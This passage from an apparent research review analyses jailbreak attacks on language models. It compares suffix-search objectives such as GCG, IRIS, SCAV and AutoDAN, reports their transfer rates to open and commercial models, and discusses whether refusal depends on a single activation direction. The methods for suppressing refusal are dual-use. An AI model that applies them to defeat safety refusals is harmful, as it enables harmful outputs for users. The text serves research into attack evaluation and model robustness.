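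That conclusion applies to models that all received the same prompts, and it doesn't carry over to attack objectives because they change the kinds of failure that occur. There are also no human labels to show which measure was more accurate. The size of an effect can also depend on the measure, even if its direction does not. Helm and colleagues compared two ways to choose a defence for a new model and found that one had an advantage of 4.1 percentage points when measured by string matching, but 0.9 when measured by the judge.

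Agreement between judges is not enough to validate them, because they can share the same bias. Zhou and colleagues found that the HarmBench and JailbreakBench judges gave similar success rates across a range of jailbreak prompts, but Zhu and colleagues found that both were too lenient on newer models.

Refusal suppression can still produce harmful answers. DSN outperformed GCG on Llama-2 as measured by both string matching and HarmBench, though its loss includes other terms besides the refusal penalty. Akar's matched suffixes, which have no target string, produced harmful answers to more than a quarter of the requests on both models. The share of answers judged harmful therefore varies widely with the attack and the model, even when refusal phrases are rare.

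### Comparing objectives fairly

A comparison of objectives should use the same model, prompt template, search procedure and computing budget for each objective, and run long enough for the target-string baseline to work. If every attack has a judged success rate close to zero, the experiment can't show which objective is better. The comparison should also test the model without a suffix, to find how many successes are counted when there is no attack, and with the refusal direction completely removed by ablation, to find how often the model then gives a harmful answer.

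Researchers should report the number of refusals, incoherent or off-topic answers, incomplete answers and harmful answers, not only the number of harmful ones. They should check the judge against human labels for a sample from each objective, because a single sample pooled across attacks would hide differences in f. The labellers should not know which attack produced each response. The search should not use the evaluation judge to decide when to stop or which suffix to keep. If an attack directly optimizes a judge's score, researchers should use a different judge to evaluate it.

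A judge that gives a binary label must also decide how much help counts as harmful. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by asking a second judge whether the attacked model's response or one from an uncensored model is more harmful. GCG's responses were judged more harmful in about 10% of comparisons when it used the usual target string. For attacks that used the researchers' own openings, the rate was as high as 50%.

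Detecting small differences requires larger tests than most of these papers use. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 1% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 420 requests for each objective. Adding requests doesn't make up for testing only one suffix, because a single search may happen to produce an unusually good or bad one. A fair comparison also requires running several independent searches for each objective and reporting how much their results vary.

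For representation objectives, researchers should also measure the refusal component after the search, at both prompt and response positions, and compare it with the component in harmful, harmless and ablated runs. If the component is low but the model still refuses, that is evidence against the claim that the direction controls refusal in these inputs. If the component stays high, the search has not met its objective, and its success rate provides little evidence about whether suppressing refusal works.

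## Do these objectives transfer better across requests and models?

A suffix that works on new requests saves an attacker from running a separate search for each one, and one that works on new models lets the attacker target closed models, whose gradients and activations are hidden. Researchers compute the refusal direction from many requests but in a single model, which is a reason to expect transfer only across requests. Yet the most extensive experiments, by Huang and colleagues on their IRIS loss, mainly test new models, often with new requests at the same time.

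### Choosing the best of 50 suffixes

Huang and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and ran a separate search on each, which gave 50 suffixes per attack. Trying every suffix on every request makes 2,500 combinations, and they summarize the results with three rates:

individual rate = share of requests on which the request's own suffix works

average rate = share of all 2,500 combinations that work

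best rate = share of requests on which the single most successful suffix works

The choice of rate can matter more than the choice of objective. With plain GCG, the individual rate was 34% and the best rate was 88% on Llama-2, compared with 2% and 18% on Llama-3. (An appendix gives the individual rate on Llama-2 as 54%, perhaps from other runs.) Both rates come from the same loss, so a paper that compares the best suffix of a new attack with the individual rate of an old one would report a large gain even if the attacks were identical.

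Part of the gain from selection is luck. Suppose all 50 suffixes had a true success rate of 34%. Measured on 50 requests, their rates would scatter around 34% with a standard deviation of

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 50) = 0.067

or 6.7 points. The highest of 50 independent measurements is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best suffix would seem to work on about 49% of requests. The observed 88% is far higher, which means that some suffixes really are better than others. The best one also worked on 80% of 50 requests from a separate dataset. That is close to the 84% that Zou and colleagues achieved on new requests by optimizing one suffix on 25 requests together, although they scored responses by matching refusal phrases and Huang and colleagues used the classifier Llama Guard 2.

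A suffix's success on the request it was optimized for poorly predicts whether it will be universal. The best Llama-3 suffix that worked on its own request succeeded on 6% of all requests, while the best that failed on its own request succeeded on 18%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the GCG searches with ten random seeds, the suffixes' success rates varied widely, but some requests still produced significantly better suffixes than others.

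### New requests on the same model

Measuring universality alone requires keeping the model fixed and changing only the requests, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did on Gemma-3-12B. They got only a slight gain from a refusal-direction loss that used the penalty from IRIS, with the usual compliant opening as the target. They compared all 45 suffixes from each condition instead of only the best, and concluded that changes to the loss brought no consistent gain.

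Changes outside the loss helped much more, including using a target written by a jailbroken copy of the model. Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak instead of random tokens more than doubled the base attack's median success, but results varied much more between runs. Replacing the usual request-plus-suffix layout with a handwritten template worked best, with every result above 60%, though Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute most of this success to the template and little to the optimization.

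One version of IRIS also starts from handwritten text, so a gain that seems to come from the refusal penalty could come from that text instead. However, the comparison on Gemma-3 may understate the penalty's effect, because Ben-Tov and Sharif reused the balance between the penalty and the likelihood term that Huang and colleagues had tuned on Llama-3.

The evidence that penalties on refusal text improve transfer is less direct, because DSN's reported success on new datasets and black-box models reflects both its penalty and its reweighted target.

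### What universal suffixes have in common

Even if adding a refusal penalty helps little, successful suffixes might still work by suppressing refusal. Ball and colleagues examined this on four models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench and tried each suffix on the 99 requests it did not come from, which gives 990,000 combinations per model. Let a be the activation for a request alone, a′ the activation after adding a suffix, and v the refusal direction. They measured three quantities:

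refusal connectivity = a·v

suffix push = a·v − a′·v

orthogonal shift = length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to v

For example, let the refusal direction v be the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) and the activation a be (5, 5), which has a refusal component of 7. A suffix that moves the activation to (2, 1) leaves a component of 2, so the push is 5. This change is parallel to v, so the orthogonal shift is zero. A suffix that moves the activation to (6, −2) also has a push of 5, but its orthogonal shift is 5.

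Ball and colleagues then used a logistic regression to estimate how each quantity relates to success when the other two stay the same. The regression also allows for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being stronger overall. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success for an increase of one standard deviation:

| Quantity | Qwen-2.5 | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Llama-3.2 |
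|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A larger push was associated with more success on every model. One standard deviation of extra push multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9 at a coefficient of 1.06, and by about 37 at a coefficient of 3.61. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on some models and negative on others. In a separate regression, similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

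When Ball and colleagues analysed each quantity separately, refusal connectivity predicted success only on Vicuna. It became a significant predictor on Qwen and Llama-2 once the regression also included the push. A simple explanation is that success depends on how much of the refusal component remains:

a′·v = refusal connectivity − suffix push

If two requests get the same push, the one that starts with a larger component also ends with a larger one, and the model is more likely to refuse it. If this explanation is right, the first two rows of the table describe a single effect.

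These are correlations, and a suffix might lower the refusal component without that being the reason the model answers. For instance, a suffix that makes a request look like part of a harmless story might lower the component but produce an answer for largely unrelated reasons. Ball and colleagues therefore tried two interventions. In the first, they had a model rephrase each request ten times and compared the change in the refusal component with the change in attack success. The correlations had the expected sign but were weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, so the component accounts for about 0.6% and 3% of the variation (the squared correlations).

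The second intervention is closer to an attack with a representation objective, since it adds a term to GCG's loss that rewards a larger push. The term was tested at six weights on 20 requests to Llama-3.2. Across 40,000 combinations of requests and suffixes, the success rate rose from 1.38% without the term to 2.14% with the best weight, but two of the weights gave lower rates than plain GCG. A similar term for the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.45% to 2.65% with its best weight (from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 combinations).

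The push term therefore increased the number of successes by about half, but raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. If researchers choose the best of six weights using the same requests that they report on, that weight will also look somewhat better than it is. The direction of the effect supports a causal role for refusal suppression, but its size is closer to the slight gain on Gemma-3 than to what the strong correlations would suggest. This is plausible if a successful suffix usually has a large push, but forcing a larger push often produces a suffix that fails for some other reason.

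### New models on the same request

The individual rates in the IRIS experiments come closest to isolating transfer between models. Each suffix faces only the request it came from, so neither new requests nor the selection of a best suffix affects the result. Each rate also averages over 50 searches, which makes it better evidence about an objective than the success of a single suffix. The source model is Llama-3-8B in every row:

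| Attack | Llama-3 (source) | Llama-2 | Average of Vicuna and two Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 0% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| SCAV | 4% | 2% | 19% |
| GCG with the IRIS loss | 58% | 8% | 87% |

The last column is an average because Huang and colleagues report the same three GCG results in two tables but assign them to different models in each, and the average is the same either way.

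With the same search procedure, the IRIS loss raised the average success rate on the three less resistant models from 21% to 87%, and it raised success on the source model, Llama-3, by a similar amount. The experiment therefore shows that IRIS is a stronger attack and that its suffixes also work on other models. It does not show that a successful IRIS suffix is more likely to transfer than a successful GCG suffix, because that would require comparing only suffixes that worked on Llama-3, and plain GCG found just one in 50 searches.

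IRIS adds a refusal penalty to GCG and changes the target. With the usual compliant opening as the target, it reached a 50% success rate on Llama-3, compared with 2% for plain GCG, so most of the gain came with the penalty. Changing the balance between the two loss terms raised the rate from 50% to 56%. The final version, which uses a target written by the ablated model, reached 58%. If that version also includes the new balance, the new target may have added as little as two points.

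Huang and colleagues also tried using each loss term alone, but they don't report the results. It is therefore unclear how well the penalty works by itself, or how well the ablated model's response works as a target without the penalty. The second question is particularly relevant because a similar target helped so much on Gemma-3.

The 48-point gain on Llama-3 measures success on the request used for the search, while the slight gain that Ben-Tov and Sharif found on Gemma-3 measures success on new requests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Plain GCG also failed almost completely on Llama-3, which left more room for improvement. The penalty may help most where the likelihood loss alone almost always fails.

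Transfer to Llama-2 was weak, with successes on only four of the 50 requests. This may be because the researchers gave Llama-2 a long system prompt about safety but gave Llama-3 only one neutral sentence. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt complied with fewer than a quarter of HarmBench requests, even with its refusal direction ablated. A safety prompt alone doesn't explain the weak transfer, though, because the Mistral models also had one and IRIS succeeded on 90% of requests to each of them.

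The loss that works best on the source model doesn't necessarily transfer best. In another variant of IRIS, Huang and colleagues strengthened the refusal vector with safety-related features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent an activation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Suffixes from this variant succeeded on 30% of requests to Llama-3, compared with 50% for the ordinary refusal vector with the usual opening, but on 32% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 8%.

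Ball and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the pair of models. GCG suffixes from Llama-3.2 worked better on the less strongly aligned Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama-3.2. From Llama-3.2 to Qwen, a larger push was again associated with more success. From Qwen to Llama-3.2, they found no significant effects, probably because there were too few successes to analyse. The regression also doesn't establish that optimizing the push in one model increases it in another, which an attacker on a closed model would need.

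### New requests to commercial models

On commercial models, Huang and colleagues changed the request and the model together. They chose the best suffix using the original 50 requests and tested it on 50 others from AdvBench. The table groups the attacks by search procedure, since IRIS works with both GCG's search and AutoDAN's:

| Search | Objective | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
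|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Target string | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG | IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | Target string | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | Probe (SCAV) | 72% | 54% | 60% | 70% |
| AutoDAN | IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

Researchers disagree about whether GCG suffixes transfer reliably. Plain GCG's results on the three GPT-4 models fit the title of Meade, Patel and Reddy's 2024 paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

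Replacing the target-string loss with IRIS raised success on all four models, by 20 to 66 points with GCG and 18 to 38 points with AutoDAN. SCAV did at least as well as the target string on every model, and its gain was by far the largest on GPT-4. Both methods suppress an internal signal related to refusal, so their gains on GPT-4 are some evidence in favour of representation objectives.

However, the search method and its starting text matter at least as much as the objective. With the IRIS loss, switching from GCG to AutoDAN raised success on GPT-4o from 22% to 76%. SCAV also beat the combination of IRIS and GCG on all three GPT-4 models. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak, and Huang and colleagues do not report how well that text works without optimization. Comparing AutoDAN with and without IRIS is still fair in this respect, because both versions start from the same kind of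 text.

With only 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent success rates p₁ and p₂ is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₂(1 − p₂)/50]

For IRIS and the target string with AutoDAN's search on GPT-4o, this gives a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24/50 + 0.56 × 0.44/50) = 0.093, so the 95% interval for the 20-point gain is roughly 2 to 38 points. On GPT-4, the gain is 38 points, plus or minus 17. The lead over SCAV on GPT-4o is 16 points, plus or minus 18, so it could be due to chance.

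These intervals treat the two sets of requests as independent. All the attacks faced the same requests, so a paired test could be more precise. Huang and colleagues report paired tests between IRIS and SCAV. In one of them, on GPT-4, IRIS does significantly better when each attack uses its best suffix (t = 2.58). But in their main results SCAV is ahead on GPT-4, 54% to 52%. That is a difference of one request in 50, which can't produce a paired t statistic larger than 1, so the test and the main results must come from different data.

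None of these calculations includes the variation between searches. Each row of the table depends on one suffix, and repeating the 50 searches might produce a better or worse one. Averaging the four GPT models shows how much the selection contributes:

| Attack | Individual rate | Best suffix on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 3% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 50.5% |
| SCAV | 7% | 64% |
| AutoDAN with the IRIS loss | 42.5% | 76% |

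Selecting the best suffix added 48 points to AutoDAN, more than the 40 points that IRIS added without selection. When both attacks use their best suffix, the advantage of IRIS falls to about 25 points. The refusal term makes a typical suffix much better, but selection already finds the rare good suffixes that the target string produces. The IRIS gain in the success rates of individual suffixes is still the strongest evidence that its objective helps on new models, because it doesn't depend on one unusually good suffix.

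It is also unclear which model's answers the researchers used to choose the best suffix. If they used the commercial model's answers, an attacker would first have to send it 2,500 queries. They describe an attacker who queries the target only once per request, which suggests they used the source model's answers.

If the attacker can try all 50 suffixes on each request, the advantage of IRIS over SCAV disappears:

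| Model | SCAV, any of 50 suffixes | AutoDAN with IRIS, any of 50 suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 78% |

SCAV is ahead on every model, but only by one to three requests. With a single suffix on o3-mini, a reasoning model, IRIS leads 66% to 40%. Different SCAV suffixes seem to succeed on different requests, so together they cover as many requests as IRIS does, although no single one is as universal.

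The three ways of counting success give very different results for IRIS on o1-mini, another reasoning model. IRIS succeeded in 538 of 2,500 attempts (21.5%), apparently from trying 50 suffixes on each of 50 requests. The best single suffix worked on 54% of requests, and at least one suffix worked on 88%. If every attempt had an independent 21.5% chance of success, almost no request would resist all 50 suffixes, so the failures must be concentrated on particular requests. An input filter blocked 1,023 of the attempts before they reached the model, so o1-mini's own refusals explain only some of the failures.

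The same suffixes were less successful on requests from a different dataset. Huang and colleagues tested the best ones on 200 HarmBench requests, and Llama Guard 2 scored both datasets:

| Model | New AdvBench requests | HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 58% |
| o1-mini | 54% | 36% |

Each row uses the same model, so the drop must come from suffixes not fully transferring to new requests, or from HarmBench requests being harder in general. The drop doesn't show whether the refusal penalty makes a suffix more universal, because the researchers did not run AutoDAN or SCAV on these models with the HarmBench requests.

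Huang and colleagues consider their success rates lower bounds because Llama Guard often misses harmful responses in other languages or in code, which IRIS sometimes produces. HarmBench's own judge gave higher rates than Llama Guard on four of the five models, but a lower rate, 26%, on GPT-4. Some responses may also have been wrongly counted as successes. One of the paper's examples pairs a request about breaking into a government database with a response full of misinformation about COVID-19. Either the example is mislabeled, or the judge accepted a harmful response that did not answer the request.

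All the commercial models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025. The comparisons between objectives may still be informative, but the success rates don't apply to current models.

### Probe-guided prompts on new models

Collu and colleagues tested whether prompts that AutoDAN's search finds with a refusal probe transfer better than prompts it finds with a target string. They optimized prompts on each of their three models and tried them on the other two, again without changing the request. Each success rate covers 100 requests, and the probes in this table are linear:

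| Source and target | Target string | Probe at layer 1 | Probe at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B to Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 48% | 81% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B to Qwen-3.6-27B | 15% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B to Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B to Qwen3Guard-4B | 27% | 5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen3Guard-4B | 34% | 42% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen-3.6-27B | 15% | 30% | 10% |

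With either Qwen model as the source, the layer-10 probe transferred better than the target string. Some of the gains are too large to be sampling error, such as the rise from 27% to 50%, which has a margin of error of about 13 points. With Llama as the source, the target string transferred better than all but the first-layer probes.

Across all the layers and both types of probe, the probe does better than the target string in 21 of 44 comparisons. An attacker who had to choose a layer in advance therefore couldn't rely on a probe to do better. Collu and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers capture refusal features that are less specific to one model, which fits the Qwen results but not the Llama ones.

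Some of the transfer also comes from the handwritten template. Without optimization, it worked on 34% of requests to Llama, 4% of those to Qwen3Guard and none of those to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. Prompts optimized on the large Qwen model with the first-layer probe had about the same success on the two smaller models, 32% on Llama and 5% on Qwen3Guard, so this optimization did not improve transfer.

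Better transfer from Qwen3Guard is also hard to attribute to the probe's measure of refusal, since reversing the probe's score barely reduced the attack's success on that model. The researchers do not report how well the prompts found with the reversed score transfer. If those prompts worked on other models just as often, the gain would come from how the search rewords the template rather than from suppressing refusal.

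## Is refusal one direction?

A loss on one direction penalizes only one component of the activation. Driving that component to zero suppresses refusal if nothing else causes it, but a model that can also refuse in some other way may keep refusing even when the loss is at its minimum.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a model refuses whenever either one exceeds 1. A harmless request sits at (0, 0) and a harmful one at (3, 2). Adding 3 to the first coordinate of the harmless request causes a refusal, and so does adding 2 to the second, so either direction alone is enough to cause refusal. A squared penalty on the first coordinate reaches its minimum at (0, 2), but the model still refuses there because the second coordinate exceeds 1.

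The difference in means can hide the second route. If every harmful request is at (3, 2), ablating the direction of (3, 2) moves them all to (0, 0), and the model complies. The second route becomes visible only when requests use the two routes in different proportions. Suppose half of the harmful requests are at (4, 0) and half at (0, 4). Their mean is (2, 2), and ablating that direction moves them to (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Each still has one coordinate above 1, so the model refuses them all.

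### Mapping a direction between architectures

The main evidence for a single direction is still Arditi and colleagues' finding that ablating it removes most refusals. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, add that the direction seems to correspond across models with very different designs. One of these, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention.

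They ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through a source model and a target model, and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. They then mapped the source's refusal direction into the target and ablated it there. As a control, they put a random direction through the same map and removed any overlap with the target's own refusal direction. The table shows how often Llama Guard 3 judged the target's responses to harmful requests unsafe:

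| Source and target | No ablation | Target's own direction | Mapped direction | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama-3.1 | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1 to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
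| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama-3.1 | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

A flexible map might build the target's refusal direction out of unrelated features of the source, so the researchers also tried a map that can only rotate. The direction rotated from Llama-3.1 to Falcon-Mamba still raised the unsafe rate to 44.0%. The result was less clear on RWKV-6, a recurrent model, where the unsafe rate was 54.7% with the rotated direction and 32.3% with the random control.

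The experiment shows that these models share an important refusal direction, but not that they have only one. Two models could share several directions, and this method maps one at a time. Ablating a target's own direction still left about half or more of its responses safe. On Llama-3.1, the direction from Falcon-Mamba worked much better than Llama's own (79.0% against 50.5%), which is hard to explain if Llama's own direction captured all of its refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan themselves describe their direction as the dominant axis of a larger subspace, and they needed a second direction to counter persona roleplay.

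### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for other refusal directions. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector so that ablating it produced harmful answers, adding it produced refusals of harmless requests, and ablating it on harmless requests changed the output as little as possible.

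On seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the learned direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, but did less damage to the models' other behavior. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means ablated and 56.7 with the learned direction ablated. The difference in means therefore seems to include some features that refusal doesn't need.

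The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone is the set of all vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular unit vectors and the weights λ are zero or positive, but not all zero. They trained the vectors so that every direction in the cone, not only its edges, would control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions they sampled became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

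A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one route to refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 4, and a harmful request sits at (3, 2). Ablating the first coordinate leaves a sum of 2, and ablating the second leaves 3, so either ablation stops the refusal. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and together with the directions between them they form a two-dimensional cone. Refusal still depends only on the component along (1, 1), and an attacker could use a loss on any direction in the cone.

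Whether the directions work independently matters more to an attacker. Perpendicular directions may not, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer considered,

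cos(h, u) = cos(h with v ablated, u)

and the same holds with u and v exchanged. Here h is the activation, and the ablation also applies at all earlier layers, so the condition covers indirect effects. The researchers added the squared differences between the two sides to their training loss. They found several directions that barely affected one another and still removed some refusals, though later ones tended to be weaker.

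On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these independent directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and ablating four or more raised it above the rate from ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers gave no such improvement. This is the strongest evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, because ablating more directions should have added little if they all acted through the same one. But ablating the difference in means alone gave a success rate of 78.6% on this model, so it captures most of the independent directions' effect.

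Input text can suppress at least one of the independent directions. Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards suppressing the first direction, and the resulting suffixes greatly suppressed it. These suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. The loss also included the usual target string, so the added term may not account for all of that success.

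### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories of requests, including those that are harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

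Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. A direction computed from all 11 categories together suppressed refusal much more broadly, as the difference in means does in the first example above.

Directions other than the safety direction can matter for jailbreaks, even though jailbreak tests mostly use harmful requests. An optimized suffix is often gibberish, and a model may respond to it by asking what the user means. A loss on the safety direction wouldn't penalize that response.

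### Harmfulness and refusal

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent the harmfulness of the request or the decision to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last chat-format token before the answer.

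The informative cases were harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. The internal representations of accepted harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests at the end of the user's message, but resembled those of accepted harmless requests at the last format token. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The first position therefore seems to represent mainly harmfulness and the second mainly refusal. Removing the format tokens also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3.

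The directions computed at the two positions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama-2. A low cosine alone is weak evidence that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon found a similar value on Qwen2.5-1.5B and at first drew that conclusion, but withdrew it because much of the difference came from harmless prompts with alarming words, which the model refused anyway.

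Zhao and colleagues' causal test is more convincing. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This separates the two concepts because making the model judge a request as more harmful should produce "Certainly", while making it more inclined to refuse should produce "No". On harmless requests to Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

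The two separate representations may be steps in a single route to refusal, where the model first represents a request as harmful and then uses that representation to refuse. As evidence for this, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests on Llama-3 raised the refusal rate to 94%, although the effect was much weaker on the other two models. If harmfulness leads to refusal only through the refusal direction, an attacker can suppress that direction and leave the representation of harm intact.

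Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks using GCG suffixes or handwritten templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal often stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. This difference makes sense because a suffix leaves the activations at the request's own tokens unchanged, while a rewording replaces those tokens.

### Restoring refusal after a prefill

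Kwon instead tried to restore refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B after a prefilled compliant opening had almost eliminated them. While the model wrote its response, Kwon added different vectors to its activations. The first was a harm direction. The second was the model's mean activation early in a normal response, where it refuses, minus its mean activation at the same stage after the prefill. Kwon calls adding this second vector a transfer of the full refusing state.

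For the third vector, Kwon used a weaker opening after which the model refused 41 harmful requests and complied with 29, and took the difference in means between these groups. Random vectors of the same length served as controls for the first two:

| Vector added | Refusals of harmful requests | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction | 42% | 13% |
| Refusing state minus complying state | 74% | 0% |
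| Refused requests minus answered requests | 0% | n/a |

The state transfer also worked on Phi-3-mini, where it restored refusals on 69% of requests, compared with 2% for the control. On Qwen, it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

Kwon concludes that the full state works because refusal is spread over many dimensions and a single direction captures only part of it. But the transferred state is also a single vector, computed as a difference in means and added like any other steering vector. The two vectors differ in the examples and token positions used to compute them. The experiment therefore shows that some refusal directions work much better than others, but not that restoring refusal requires more than one.

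The same problem affects Kwon's second argument, about predicting whether the model will refuse after the weaker opening. The best difference in means had an AUC of 0.73, so it ranked a refused request above an answered one 73% of the time. A linear probe with access to the whole activation reached about 0.85. But the probe's score, w·h + b, also depends on only one direction, w. The gap suggests that the difference in means is a poor choice of direction, though the estimate comes from only 70 requests. On another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the probe had no advantage.

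### How roleplay weakens refusal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced how handwritten roleplay prompts interfere with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. For each pair they measured the difference between the harmful and harmless activations, first without the roleplay (d₀) and then with it (d₁). The score

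(d₁·d₀) / |d₀|²

gives the share of the original difference that remains. If d₀ is (4, 0) and d₁ is (0.4, 1), for example, the score is 1.6/16 = 0.1.

In the later layers, when roleplay turned a refusal into an answer, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. When the model still refused, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues call this drop safety-relay attenuation. It fits Zhao and colleagues' account, since the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but the distinction has less effect where the answer begins.

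With the best settings, adding back the missing difference restored refusals on 100% of the affected requests, and ablating d₀ stopped refusals on 96.8% of plain harmful requests. The researchers tested the vectors on the same requests they used to compute them. Even so, the results suggest that moving along one direction near the start of the answer can largely turn refusal on or off.

The researchers divided the prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to the scenario and closing instructions together raised it by another 12.4.

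In Llama-3.1-8B, these parts acted through different components. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads with the same heads' outputs for the request without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, replacing one layer's MLP output lowered compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing the outputs of three heads in another layer lowered it by 29.5.

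Several components can therefore influence refusal even if they all ultimately act through the same direction. A suffix search could exploit any of them, and a loss on that direction would reward the suffix whichever component it used. The loss would miss only a component that affects refusal without acting through that direction.

### What each view predicts for attacks

If refusal depends on one direction, a penalty on that direction should be enough. The remaining component should predict whether the model refuses, and penalizing further directions should add little. If refusal has several independent routes, some requests should still meet refusals after the component reaches zero, and those requests should be the ones that rely on another route. The loss would then need a term for each route, such as

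loss = (h·r₁)² + (h·r₂)² + … + (h·r_k)²

A direct test would run the same suffix search twice, penalizing one refusal direction in the first run and several in the second, then compare how often the model still refuses. Cakar and colleagues' broader losses don't test this, because they penalized the same direction at more layers and tokens. A loss with more terms might do worse, since fewer suffixes could satisfy all of them at once.

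The two views also have different implications for transfer. If models share a single refusal direction up to a rotation, a suffix that suppresses it in one model has a good chance of suppressing it in another, provided both process the suffix in similar ways. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their maps on ordinary prompts, so it's unclear whether the correspondence holds for gibberish suffixes.

If models refuse through several routes and rely on them to different degrees, a suffix might suppress only the route that matters most in the source model and fail on a model that depends on another. This would explain why the refusal vector that worked better on the source model transferred less well to Llama-2 in Huang and colleagues' tests, but that result comes from only one pair of models.

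### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and it can store a decision to refuse in that text as well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The ablation also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so the direction is harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

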